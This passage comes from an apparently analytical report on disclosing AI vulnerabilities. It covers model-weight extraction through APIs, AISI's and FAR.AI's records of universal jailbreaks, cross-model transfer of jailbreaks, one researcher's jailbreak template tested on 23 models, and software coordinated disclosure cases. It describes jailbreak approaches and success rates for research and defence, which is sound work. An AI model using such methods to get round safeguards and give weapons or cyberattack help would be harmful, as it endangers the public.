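The second case is model extraction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000. This layer turns a model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word or part of a word. Its dimensions hint at the size of the whole model, which companies often keep secret. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer and knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered.

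According to the blog post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had the basic method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a demonstration in November and in December notified every vulnerable service they knew of, along with several others in case a variant worked there. Google changed its API after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out after both changes.

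Each company restricted requests that combine two optional API features. Carlini and colleagues had found that the attack cost about ten times as much with one feature as with both, so the restriction made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. By their estimate for GPT-3.5, a tenfold increase would bring the price to around $20,000, which a rival company could easily afford.

Stronger defences were available, but they would have caused more problems for honest customers. The operators could have removed the more important feature, but developers use it to hold answers to a fixed format or to imitate a custom-trained model. Adding random noise to the scores would stop the attack but make the models less useful. Limiting the number of queries would require the operator to track everyone's requests, which creates a privacy risk. Anthropic had never offered the feature, so it had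 nothing to fix.

Carlini and colleagues defended publication partly by arguing that another group had found the same flaw independently, so malicious people probably would too. API outputs have continued to reveal small secrets. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used these outputs to work out the number format that several later models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0, use to calculate their scores.

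Both original fixes arrived close to the 90-day deadline. This fits the model by Arora and his co-authors, in which the vendor takes as long as the deadline allows, but it also fits a company that needs time to change a feature its customers rely on. In the Dropbox case, however, OpenAI asked for 90 days and used 5. Three cases from one winter, all involving OpenAI, aren't enough to show whether vendors generally take as long as the deadline allows.

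The illustration depends heavily on the guess that the operator needs 5 days to fix the attack. If the operator needs 90 days, publishing on the first day is worth −250 instead of +175. If the researchers tell only the operator and publish after those 90 days, the value is +110. Private notice is therefore much more important when the operator is slow, even though the fix reaches everyone at once.

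### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

Neither case was a jailbreak in the usual sense of extracting forbidden help. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that operators watch for new attacks and react quickly instead of trying to build a model that resists everything. The team tested how well an operator could respond to jailbreaks after seeing very few of them.

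Their benchmark used six known jailbreak methods against three models: GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. A separate language model, Llama Guard 2, filtered each model's input. The defender saw from one to a few successful examples of each method. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method on other harmful topics, a step called "jailbreak proliferation". The researchers adapted the defence using these imitations and a set of harmless requests. They then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions it had not seen, which stood in for attackers who adapt.

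Of the five defences compared, retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each method, it cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the filter was trained on all of them. An operator can therefore make up for a shortage of real examples by spending more on computing.

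Another defence used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the known attacks. It cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but its performance dropped much more against the altered versions. OpenAI's first filter for the training-data attack had a similar weakness, though the company may have built it with a different technique.

In the earlier calculation about partial fixes, publication broke even when the fix blocked about 89% of attempts. At 93.6%, the value of publishing through the hosted model would be about +70, and at 99.6% it would be about +168. Real attackers may do better than the altered versions in the benchmark, because the researchers prepared those versions in advance and nobody studied the new filter to design an attack that beats it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the response worked might find ways around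 it.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The team had tuned it to keep refusals about the same, measuring them on real questions that people had asked ChatGPT. But the filter had also learned from that same collection of conversations, so it might refuse unfamiliar harmless requests more often, such as a specialist's questions about toxicology.

Since 2024, operators have put much work into both filters and machine-generated attacks. Anthropic built a filter system called constitutional classifiers, and testers from the UK government helped find and fix attacks on it. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 A100 chip-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search was more ambitious than Peng and colleagues' imitations because it looked for attacks that nobody had reported yet. OpenAI also says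 it continues to test the model after release.

### The UK institute's record on universal jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest public record of repeated attacks and fixes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Davies described his team's two years of work with most of the leading developers. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, reports them and helps fix them.

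Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about forty times as long, though he called time a rough measure. He attributed the difference to deliberate investment in filters and training, because more capable models without that investment were only slightly harder to break.

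The investment was also narrow. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with the biological misuse that the developer had chosen to guard against, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This probably explains why public reports seem to contradict one another. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, even though OpenAI and outside experts had tested it for about 5,000 hours. The groups' examples were about explosive devices, so they are little evidence about the biological safeguards.

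Even so, Davies's team had broken every model it had tried. In 2026, AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of the system card. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took steps against them before release.

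OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. This is a reasonable answer to a jailbreak that yields one bad reply, but a weaker one to AISI's jailbreaks, which, according to Penligent, kept working through long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them.

The same model did much better in a different test. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of GPT-5.6, or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at a cost of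 more than $14,200 for computing and other expenses.

The two results are compatible because FAR.AI used a basic set of known techniques, and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", while AISI's experts searched for new ones. FAR.AI's test is more relevant to publication because it measures what an attacker can do with methods that are already public. Its results suggest that the best-defended operators can withstand a large body of published attacks. People can still discover new ones, however. Five days after the press release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

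OpenAI has since moved on to newer models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's tests of two of them, but AISI used versions without the public safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results measure what the models can do, not how well the fixes work. Davies expected the contest to continue because attackers had found more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved.

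### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly

Google doesn't think a disclosure programme is the right way to handle jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that reason, saying some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they could flag a particular answer but couldn't describe the method that produced it.

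Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fix". If it means removing the underlying weakness, Google has a strong case. Years of work have not produced a model that AISI cannot break, and the paper on the ChatGPT attack says the weaknesses behind it will probably be hard to repair. If it means stopping a particular attack, the reply to Google is stronger. OpenAI widened a filter in 5 days, and Peng and colleagues needed only one example per method to block most attempts.

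The second meaning matters more for the value of publishing, because exposure to a published attack ends when that attack stops working. Operators also have no reason to refuse reports while a long research programme continues. The method of Peng and colleagues needs only a few examples, and a good report supplies one. Google made a partial change about three months after Carlini and colleagues reported the model-stealing attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the two most resistant models but found 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same public techniques, which suggests that Gemini lacked some fixes available today.

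Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case has weaknesses too. The evidence that a few examples are enough comes mainly from a laboratory test on six known methods. A filter written in a hurry may also block harmless requests, as OpenAI's seems to have done in December 2023. And Gleave's organisation runs the tests that make Google's model look weak.

Their most persuasive evidence is about operators that don't respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. Gleave, who has contacts at most developers, says that they listen but often contest the severity of a finding, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. One possible reason is that, as scholars have warned, a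 written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues the developer for negligence.

An operator's central control of a model doesn't protect users if the operator ignores a private report. A researcher in Barton-Cooper's position could still publish the method to force a response, but anyone who wanted the same instructions would have a working jailbreak until the company acted.

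## When several providers share the same weakness

A jailbreak found on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, although the companies train their models separately. Researchers call this transfer. When a jailbreak transfers, each company has to fix its own system, and someone who wants forbidden help needs only one capable model that hasn't been fixed.

### Why attacks transfer

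In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model. A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores and its success as the highest, since an attacker who can ask ten times needs only one useful answer.

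The team also measured how similar the models were internally. A model turns each text it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and texts it treats as similar get similar lists. For each model, the team linked each of 10,000 harmless prompts to the 100 others with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of links they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure did not simply record which requests the models refuse.

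The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and his co-authors tested whether similar models share weaknesses only because the same company gave them the same safety training. They trained models from one family to imitate the answers that models from another family gave to harmless requests. The imitator's representations moved closer to those of its target, and jailbreaks made for the imitator then worked better on the target. The training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests, so the imitator could not have copied them. If this holds for commercial models, a company that trains a model on a competitor's answers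 probably makes it easier for attacks to transfer between the two companies' models.

Attacks built on one model still don't transfer reliably to others. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), researchers built attacks on a small Llama 2 model and tested them on other models. One method worked fairly often on GPT-3.5 but never on GPT-4 or the larger Llama 2 model, even though one might expect the two Llama 2 models to share weaknesses. The researchers conjecture that models represent harmfulness differently because their designs, data and training differ.

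The type of attack probably explains part of the disagreement. Some attacks are strings of near-gibberish that a computer search has tuned to one model's weights. In an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says these transfer to other models less well than they used to because companies' training methods have diverged. He says many of the most effective techniques today are closer to social engineering, the tricks con artists use. These rely on a model's ability to follow ordinary language, which every useful chatbot has. Bruce Schneier's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* quotes a study in which harmful requests in poems written by people succeeded 62% of the time on average. The study found weaknesses across model families and safety training methods.

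Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks made for large models also work on small ones. If they do, an operator could try a suspicious request on a small model before the large one answers it.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

In September 2026 Barton-Cooper published tests of one undisclosed jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, not including OpenAI. He put 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons into the same template, without adjusting it for each model. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers against a rubric. Only a perfect score counted as a success, so partial help counted as a failure.

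The table gives results for two models from each developer, or one where he tested only one. Many recent models can use reasoning, which means working through a problem in hidden or partly visible text before answering. He ran most models both with reasoning set low or off and with it set high.

| Developer | Model | Success, reasoning low or off | Success, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
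| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | not available |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1% | 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 23% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |
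| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 1% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13% | 0% |

The jailbreak also never succeeded on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Its one success on Muse Spark was probably a grading error. It succeeded 99% of the time on R1, the third DeepSeek model, so it worked almost every time on all the DeepSeek models tested.

He combined tricks that were already public into one template, then removed its six parts one at a time. Five of them mattered for at least one model, but which ones mattered varied by model. Removing one part cut the attack's success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because each model has its own weak points, a combination can work on more models than a simpler attack would, and a change that stops the attack on one model may do little on another. The comparison is imperfect because removing a part also shortened the prompt.

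A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok and found that some of the instructions were incomplete or scientifically flawed, but that the models had given extensive detail a person could act on. Barton-Cooper evaluated only one version of the template, and the published rates come from a single run of the 179 requests. He estimates that the automatic grader misjudged about 1% of the successes.

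### Whether reporting made the models safer

Barton-Cooper came across the jailbreak on 9 September 2025 while building a tool for another project. He needed two to three hours to make it reliable on one model and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He began telling developers that month, using personal contacts where there was no official channel. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to a report in October. By the time he published, some developers had fixed the problem and others had released new models that still had it.

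Most developers' newer models did better than their older ones, but the table doesn't show how much of that improvement came from Barton-Cooper's reports. It mostly compares different models, and developers change a great deal between releases. Anthropic is the clearest case. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the company introduced its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four months before Barton-Cooper found the jailbreak.

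Grok 4 is the closest case to a comparison of one model before and after a report. Barton-Cooper found it among the easiest models to jailbreak between September and November 2025, but in later testing jailbreaks succeeded only 11% of the time. He noticed that Grok's visible reasoning now often mentioned a biological-risk flag just before it refused. SpaceXAI may have acted on his report, but it has not confirmed this, and a flag for biological risk looks more like a general safeguard than a fix for one template.

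Other explanations are just as hard to rule out. The companies could have learned from a similar prompt that a well-known jailbreaker published independently. Barton-Cooper could report only to developers he managed to reach, and companies that are easier to reach may also invest more in safeguards. To isolate the effect of a report, someone would have to test specific versions of the models from before and after it, and compare the results with those for a similar unreported attack.

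### FAR.AI's leaderboard

One jailbreak can miss weaknesses that another would find. Grok 4.5 resisted Barton-Cooper's template almost completely, but it did worst of the four flagship models in FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026), the test of 1,500 combined attacks from the previous section.

Timm and his co-authors at FAR.AI drew 1,000 of the attacks at random from several hundred million possible combinations of techniques. An experienced tester assembled the other 500 by hand. The team ran every attack on 40 harmful requests, eight in each of five fields, and dropped any that failed on more than half the requests in a field. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests in that field under the same rule, and then on all 72. The three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to those 72.

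| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. The search found no universal jailbreak, so one must be rare among such combinations, if it exists at all, and finding it would probably cost at least that much. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one field, and the cost fell to $24 in cybersecurity alone, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

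All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The jailbreak counts are probably too low, because when people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic grader had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the failures. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust after each refusal, which work better against strong defences but cost more.

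Adaptive attackers can change how models rank by vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models from five companies with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. In the conversations, attack success ranged from about 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had done relatively badly on single requests, to 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, attack success rose from about 18% with single requests to 73% in conversations.

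FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear. All four companies have since released newer models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the July ranking may be out of date. A newer public tracker from Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also does private testing for AI developers, measures prompt injection. Gray Swan launched it in December and says it pays for the evaluations itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and in 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Google had one of the two weakest models in FAR.AI's jailbreak test and the strongest in Gray Swan's injection test, so which provider is weakest depends on the attack and the date.

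### Whether AI is only as safe as its weakest model

In an announcement subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will try others. If the models are close substitutes for the attacker's purpose, only the cheapest route matters. On FAR.AI's figures, the cheapest of the four costs $58. That price would not change if Google alone matched the best safeguards, and it would rise to $278 if SpaceXAI alone did. It would pass $14,000 only if both did. The same effect appeared in the earlier calculation, where attackers moved to the company that was slowest to fix the attack.

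The argument fails if the weaker model cannot do what the attacker needs. A badly protected model that writes poor malware doesn't help an attacker who needs excellent malware, so in that case the best model's safeguards are the ones that matter. FAR.AI's test doesn't show how often this happens, because its graders checked whether answers were detailed, relevant and compliant, but not whether they were correct. Barton-Cooper's results have the same gap for most fields. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything, but that shows only that it rarely refused.

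Weakly guarded models will probably often be capable enough for misuse. Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Gleave estimates in the Cognitive Revolution interview that other developers are three to six months behind OpenAI. If so, safeguards on the leading model delay misuse of its newest abilities by some months, until a less protected competitor catches up.

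Weaknesses also vary by field. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were much harder to break on biology than on chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Using FAR.AI's attacks, someone seeking help with a biological weapon would have found none of the four models easy to break, while someone seeking help with explosives would have found two. Averaging across fields or naming a single weakest provider hides this difference.

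Switching models also has drawbacks for the attacker. FAR.AI's announcement describes a race in which the attacker may give up, attract attention or find a model on which the attack works. Each attempt gives another company a chance to notice, although Gleave says suspended users can easily buy new accounts from resellers. With prompt injection, the attacker usually can't switch, because the victim or the victim's software supplier chose the model. Someone whose assistant runs on Gemini 4 Argon benefits from its low attack success rate whatever happens to users of Nemotron.

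The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and the system accounts for substitutes. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the most important score is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already get from other models and tools. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score zero, since criminals already sell that service.

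This is a sensible way to rank urgent work, but it could mislead companies about a jailbreak that transfers between models. Suppose the same attack works on five equally capable models. Breaking any one of them gives an attacker nothing new if the other four are already broken, so each company could rate the attack as minor and leave it alone. All five would then stay vulnerable, even though fixing all of them would deny attackers the models' help. The rating makes more sense if the companies judge the attack across every model it affects.

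### What a shared weakness means for publishing

Publishing a transferable attack exposes every affected model to attackers at once. If the researcher has warned only one company, the others have had no time to prepare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the secrecy terms of some reporting programmes leave it unclear whether researchers may warn other companies.

Withholding the exact prompt helps less than it seems to. Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to work poorly word for word, because companies block them, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new forms. But defenders could also study the published techniques, and two companies withstood every combination that FAR.AI tried. Timm and colleagues attribute that resistance to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The companies with weak results could have read the same papers, so publishing more attack details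 would probably not have been enough to make them act.

A published comparison may put more pressure on the weakest companies, since it shows customers and governments that competitors have done better. FAR.AI named the models and gave the number of jailbreaks, but left operational details out of the public report and sent the companies a full version beforehand. Barton-Cooper published success rates and kept the template private. He worried that naming vulnerable models would direct attackers to them, but decided that warning developers and the public mattered more. Naming the models probably gives little help to attackers who can try several chatbots themselves in an afternoon. It gives more help to those who would otherwise have stopped at the first refusal, and the comparison stays useful to them until the weakest companies respond.

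## How software vendors coordinate fixes for a shared flaw

Software companies have dealt with shared flaws for decades. Many programs contain the same borrowed code or follow the same published standard, so one mistake can expose the customers of dozens of vendors. If one vendor fixes its product first, attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and attack the other vendors' customers. Vendors therefore try to prepare their fixes in secret and release them on the same day. Security specialists call this multi-party coordinated disclosure.

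### From first report to joint release

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process in which participants keep asking what they should do with what they know, and "who else needs to know what, and when". The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

The first job is to find out who has the flaw. The finder usually knows one affected product and has to trace the faulty code or design to others. Vendors often copy code without keeping a public record of it, and CERT/CC's list of common problems, *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, includes flaws that affect "unknown downstream vendors". Even a known company can be hard to reach. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through links in text messages, describes 150 reports sent to the services responsible, which drew 18 responses,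 7 of which led to fixes. One service had published an encryption key for confidential reports that had expired nearly three years earlier, and another had assumed the email reporting the flaw was a scam.

When many vendors are involved, the finder can hand the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC warns that communication between pairs of participants does not scale well. Five parties form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225, but a coordinator for fifty parties needs only fifty lines of contact. The coordinator also settles disputes and finds vendors the finder doesn't know about.

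The coordinator then shares a description of the flaw, a way to reproduce it and, if possible, a proposed fix. Vendors move at different speeds, so one may have a patch ready while another is still deciding whether the report is genuine. *Designing Vultron* (2022), by Allen Householder of CERT/CC, addresses this with a set of rules that would let the participants' case-tracking systems exchange updates automatically. CERT/CC lists it among the works its current protocol builds on. Each participant tracks three things separately: its own handling of the report (received, judged valid, accepted or put off), the state of the embargo, and the state of the flaw in the world.

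Householder and his colleague Jonathan Spring describe the state of a flaw using six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is deployed, the public learns of the flaw, somebody publishes an exploit, and attacks begin. They count 70 possible orders for these events. The aim of coordination is to make the first three happen before the last three, but often only the first two do, because many users install a fix only after the public announcement.

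Next, the parties agree on an embargo. Vultron lets them start with the shortest period that any of them proposes and negotiate an extension afterwards, so they have an embargo even if they disagree about its length. CERT/CC notes that cases with more parties and products usually take longer to resolve, even when the flaw itself is simple. But it also warns that a leak becomes more likely with more parties, as in the earlier leak calculation, and with more time, so it suggests that finders and vendors consider a shorter embargo for larger cases.

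On the agreed day, the vendors release their patches and the coordinator publishes a notice listing the affected products. Under Vultron's rules, the parties end the embargo early if the flaw or an exploit becomes public, and should end it if they see evidence of attacks. They then publish whatever fixes they have, along with temporary measures such as switching off the faulty feature.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, treats failures of coordination as a normal part of the work. Its 2016 draft, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination*, goes through a series of cases, ending with publication or exploitation of a flaw before the vendor knows about it. FIRST issued a later version in 2020. According to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, FIRST's six principles include minimising exposure, responding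 quickly to early disclosure and using coordinators when appropriate.

### Four shared flaws

The four cases below differ in how many parties knew the secret and how long they kept it.

| Flaw | Private notice began | Became public | Told in advance | How secrecy ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw | By March 2008 | 8 July 2008 | Dozens of vendors | With joint patches, as planned |
| Meltdown and Spectre | June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | Three chip designers, then large operating-system and cloud companies | Six days early |
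| Trojan Source | July 2021 | 1 November 2021 | 19 organisations | As planned |
| Dirty Frag | 29–30 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Linux kernel maintainers, then a private list of Linux distributors | Five days early |

The first flaw was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could plant false answers in the servers that do this translation and send people to an impostor's site. On 31 March, 16 engineers met at Microsoft's campus and chose a single change that every maker of DNS software could adopt. The vendors released it together on 8 July.

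Dozens of organisations had kept the secret for more than three months. This was easier because the people who wrote DNS software were a well-known group. The change also helped preserve secrecy because it added randomness to every query, which revealed little about the attack it was meant to stop.

Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate until he could explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August. The details stayed private for only 13 days. On 21 July a researcher published a good guess, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed confirmed it by mistake, and working attack code appeared two days later. Kaminsky ran a web page that tested whether a visitor's DNS server was vulnerable. The share that failed fell from 86% in the first days after the patch to 52% around 24 July, about when the attack code came out. Visitors chose to take the test, so they may not be typical. The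 vendors had coordinated very well, but they couldn't make DNS server operators install the patch.

Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processors, let a program read data it shouldn't be able to access, such as another program's passwords. A researcher on Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later, because the fix required changes to operating systems and to the processors' internal code.

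Linux developers work in public, so outsiders noticed them rushing through a change that would slow the kernel, the core of the operating system, without a convincing explanation. In late December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips did not need the change, which pointed to the underlying flaws. Press reports followed, and the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January. Other research teams had independently found them during the embargo.

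Limiting the information to a few companies did not prevent this, and it left out people who could have used the information. Intel had not told the US government, and it later explained to a committee of Congress that it had seen no sign of exploitation. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. It first said that only a new processor would fully remove the problem, but soon advised installing updates instead. Some smaller cloud companies and operating-system projects also had no time to prepare. Intel had seven months to work on a fix, but on 22 January it asked customers to stop installing the first version of its processor update because it was making some machines restart unexpectedly.

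In Trojan Source, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that invisible characters could make a program's source code look different to a human reviewer from what the computer would run, so an attacker could get malicious code through a review. The weakness affected most programming languages, as well as code editors and code-sharing sites. Boucher and Anderson set a 99-day embargo, which held until publication on 1 November 2021.

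Boucher and Anderson dealt directly with 19 organisations, all of which confirmed that they had received the report, but only nine committed to a patch. Eleven had programmes that pay for reports, and five of these paid. Some recipients argued that somebody else should fix the problem, since a compiler (the program that translates source code for the computer), an editor and a website could each have blocked the characters. *Talking Trojan* (2022) used the case as a natural experiment to compare companies with non-profit projects, and organisations that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced the job. Outsourced services coped poorly with a report that fitted none of their usual categories. About half of the informed parties did not plan to act, and a longer embargo would not have changed that.

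### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag, the most recent case, shows how the work of fixing a flaw can reveal it. It consists of two flaws in the Linux kernel that together let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Nearly all Linux distributions were affected, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*. A distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is a packaged version of Linux that its distributor maintains and updates.

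In the Linux community, the kernel security team works only on getting bugs fixed. A private mailing list, linux-distros, usually handles coordination among distributors, and a public list, oss-security, handles disclosure, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim contacted the kernel maintainers about the Dirty Frag vulnerability on 29 and 30 April 2026. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that he also sent proposed patches to the public mailing list for kernel networking code. On 7 May he gave linux-distros the full details and a working exploit, and agreed on a five-day embargo. A forum post, *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, quotes his timeline, which includes an agreement to publish everything if a third party published an exploit first.

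A third party did so the same day. Kim then published his own account at the distributors' request, before any of them had a patch ready. By 8 May, according to The Record, AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and temporary measures, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. Greg KH, a leading kernel maintainer, confirmed that day in *Re: Dirty Frag* (2026) that the latest kernel releases fixed the first flaw but no release fixed the second.

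This may not have been the leak that early reports described. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) says he built one of the published exploits from the public fix for the first flaw. Another researcher had said publicly that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed a week earlier. SiCk had no contact with the private list and did not know the planned date, and he apologised to Kim. It is not certain who Kim meant by the third party, so someone else may have been involved. But if SiCk's account is right, the embargo covered an attack that a skilled reader could already reconstruct from the public fix.

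The cases fit the leak arithmetic only loosely. The DNS group was large and kept its secret for over three months, while a secret shared with linux-distros was out within hours. Meltdown and Dirty Frag both came out early because Linux developers had to prepare the fixes in public. The number of people who know about a flaw matters less if outsiders can discover it on their own.

### What disclosure does to vendors' speed

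*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC with those of SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. It estimated the chance that a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw would release a patch on a given day. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly when a source other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. Open source vendors were faster than closed source vendors.

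If the daily chance of a patch is constant, multiplying it by 2.5 cuts the average wait to 40% of what it was, so TN/TP in the second section's model is 2.5. Publishing then helps only if the extra misuse is less than 1.5 times the misuse that would happen anyway. The illustration assumed it was four times, and on that guess, publishing before a patch would do net harm even though it clearly speeds up the vendor.

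In the illustration, the operator of a hosted model speeds up 40-fold, mostly because it learns that the attack exists. Many vendors in the 2010 study already had a private report, so the factor of 2.5 is closer to the effect of publicity on a vendor that knows of the problem. That factor covers only the release of patches, not their installation. The study's data come from the early 2000s, and vendors may respond differently now that automatic updates are common.

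*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), by Arora, Forman and colleagues, found that vendors patched a shared flaw faster when more other vendors had it, whether those were rivals in the same market or companies in other markets. Rivals add pressure because customers can compare them. A company in a different market doesn't add that pressure, but when it patches first it reveals the flaw, so the others have to hurry.

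This is encouraging for AI companies that share a weakness, and it seems to contradict Varian's weakest-link result. The difference is probably that attackers can target customers whose software is unpatched, which gives those customers a reason to complain or leave. The 2010 result therefore applies better to prompt injection than to jailbreaks that harm third parties.

### The argument over 90 days

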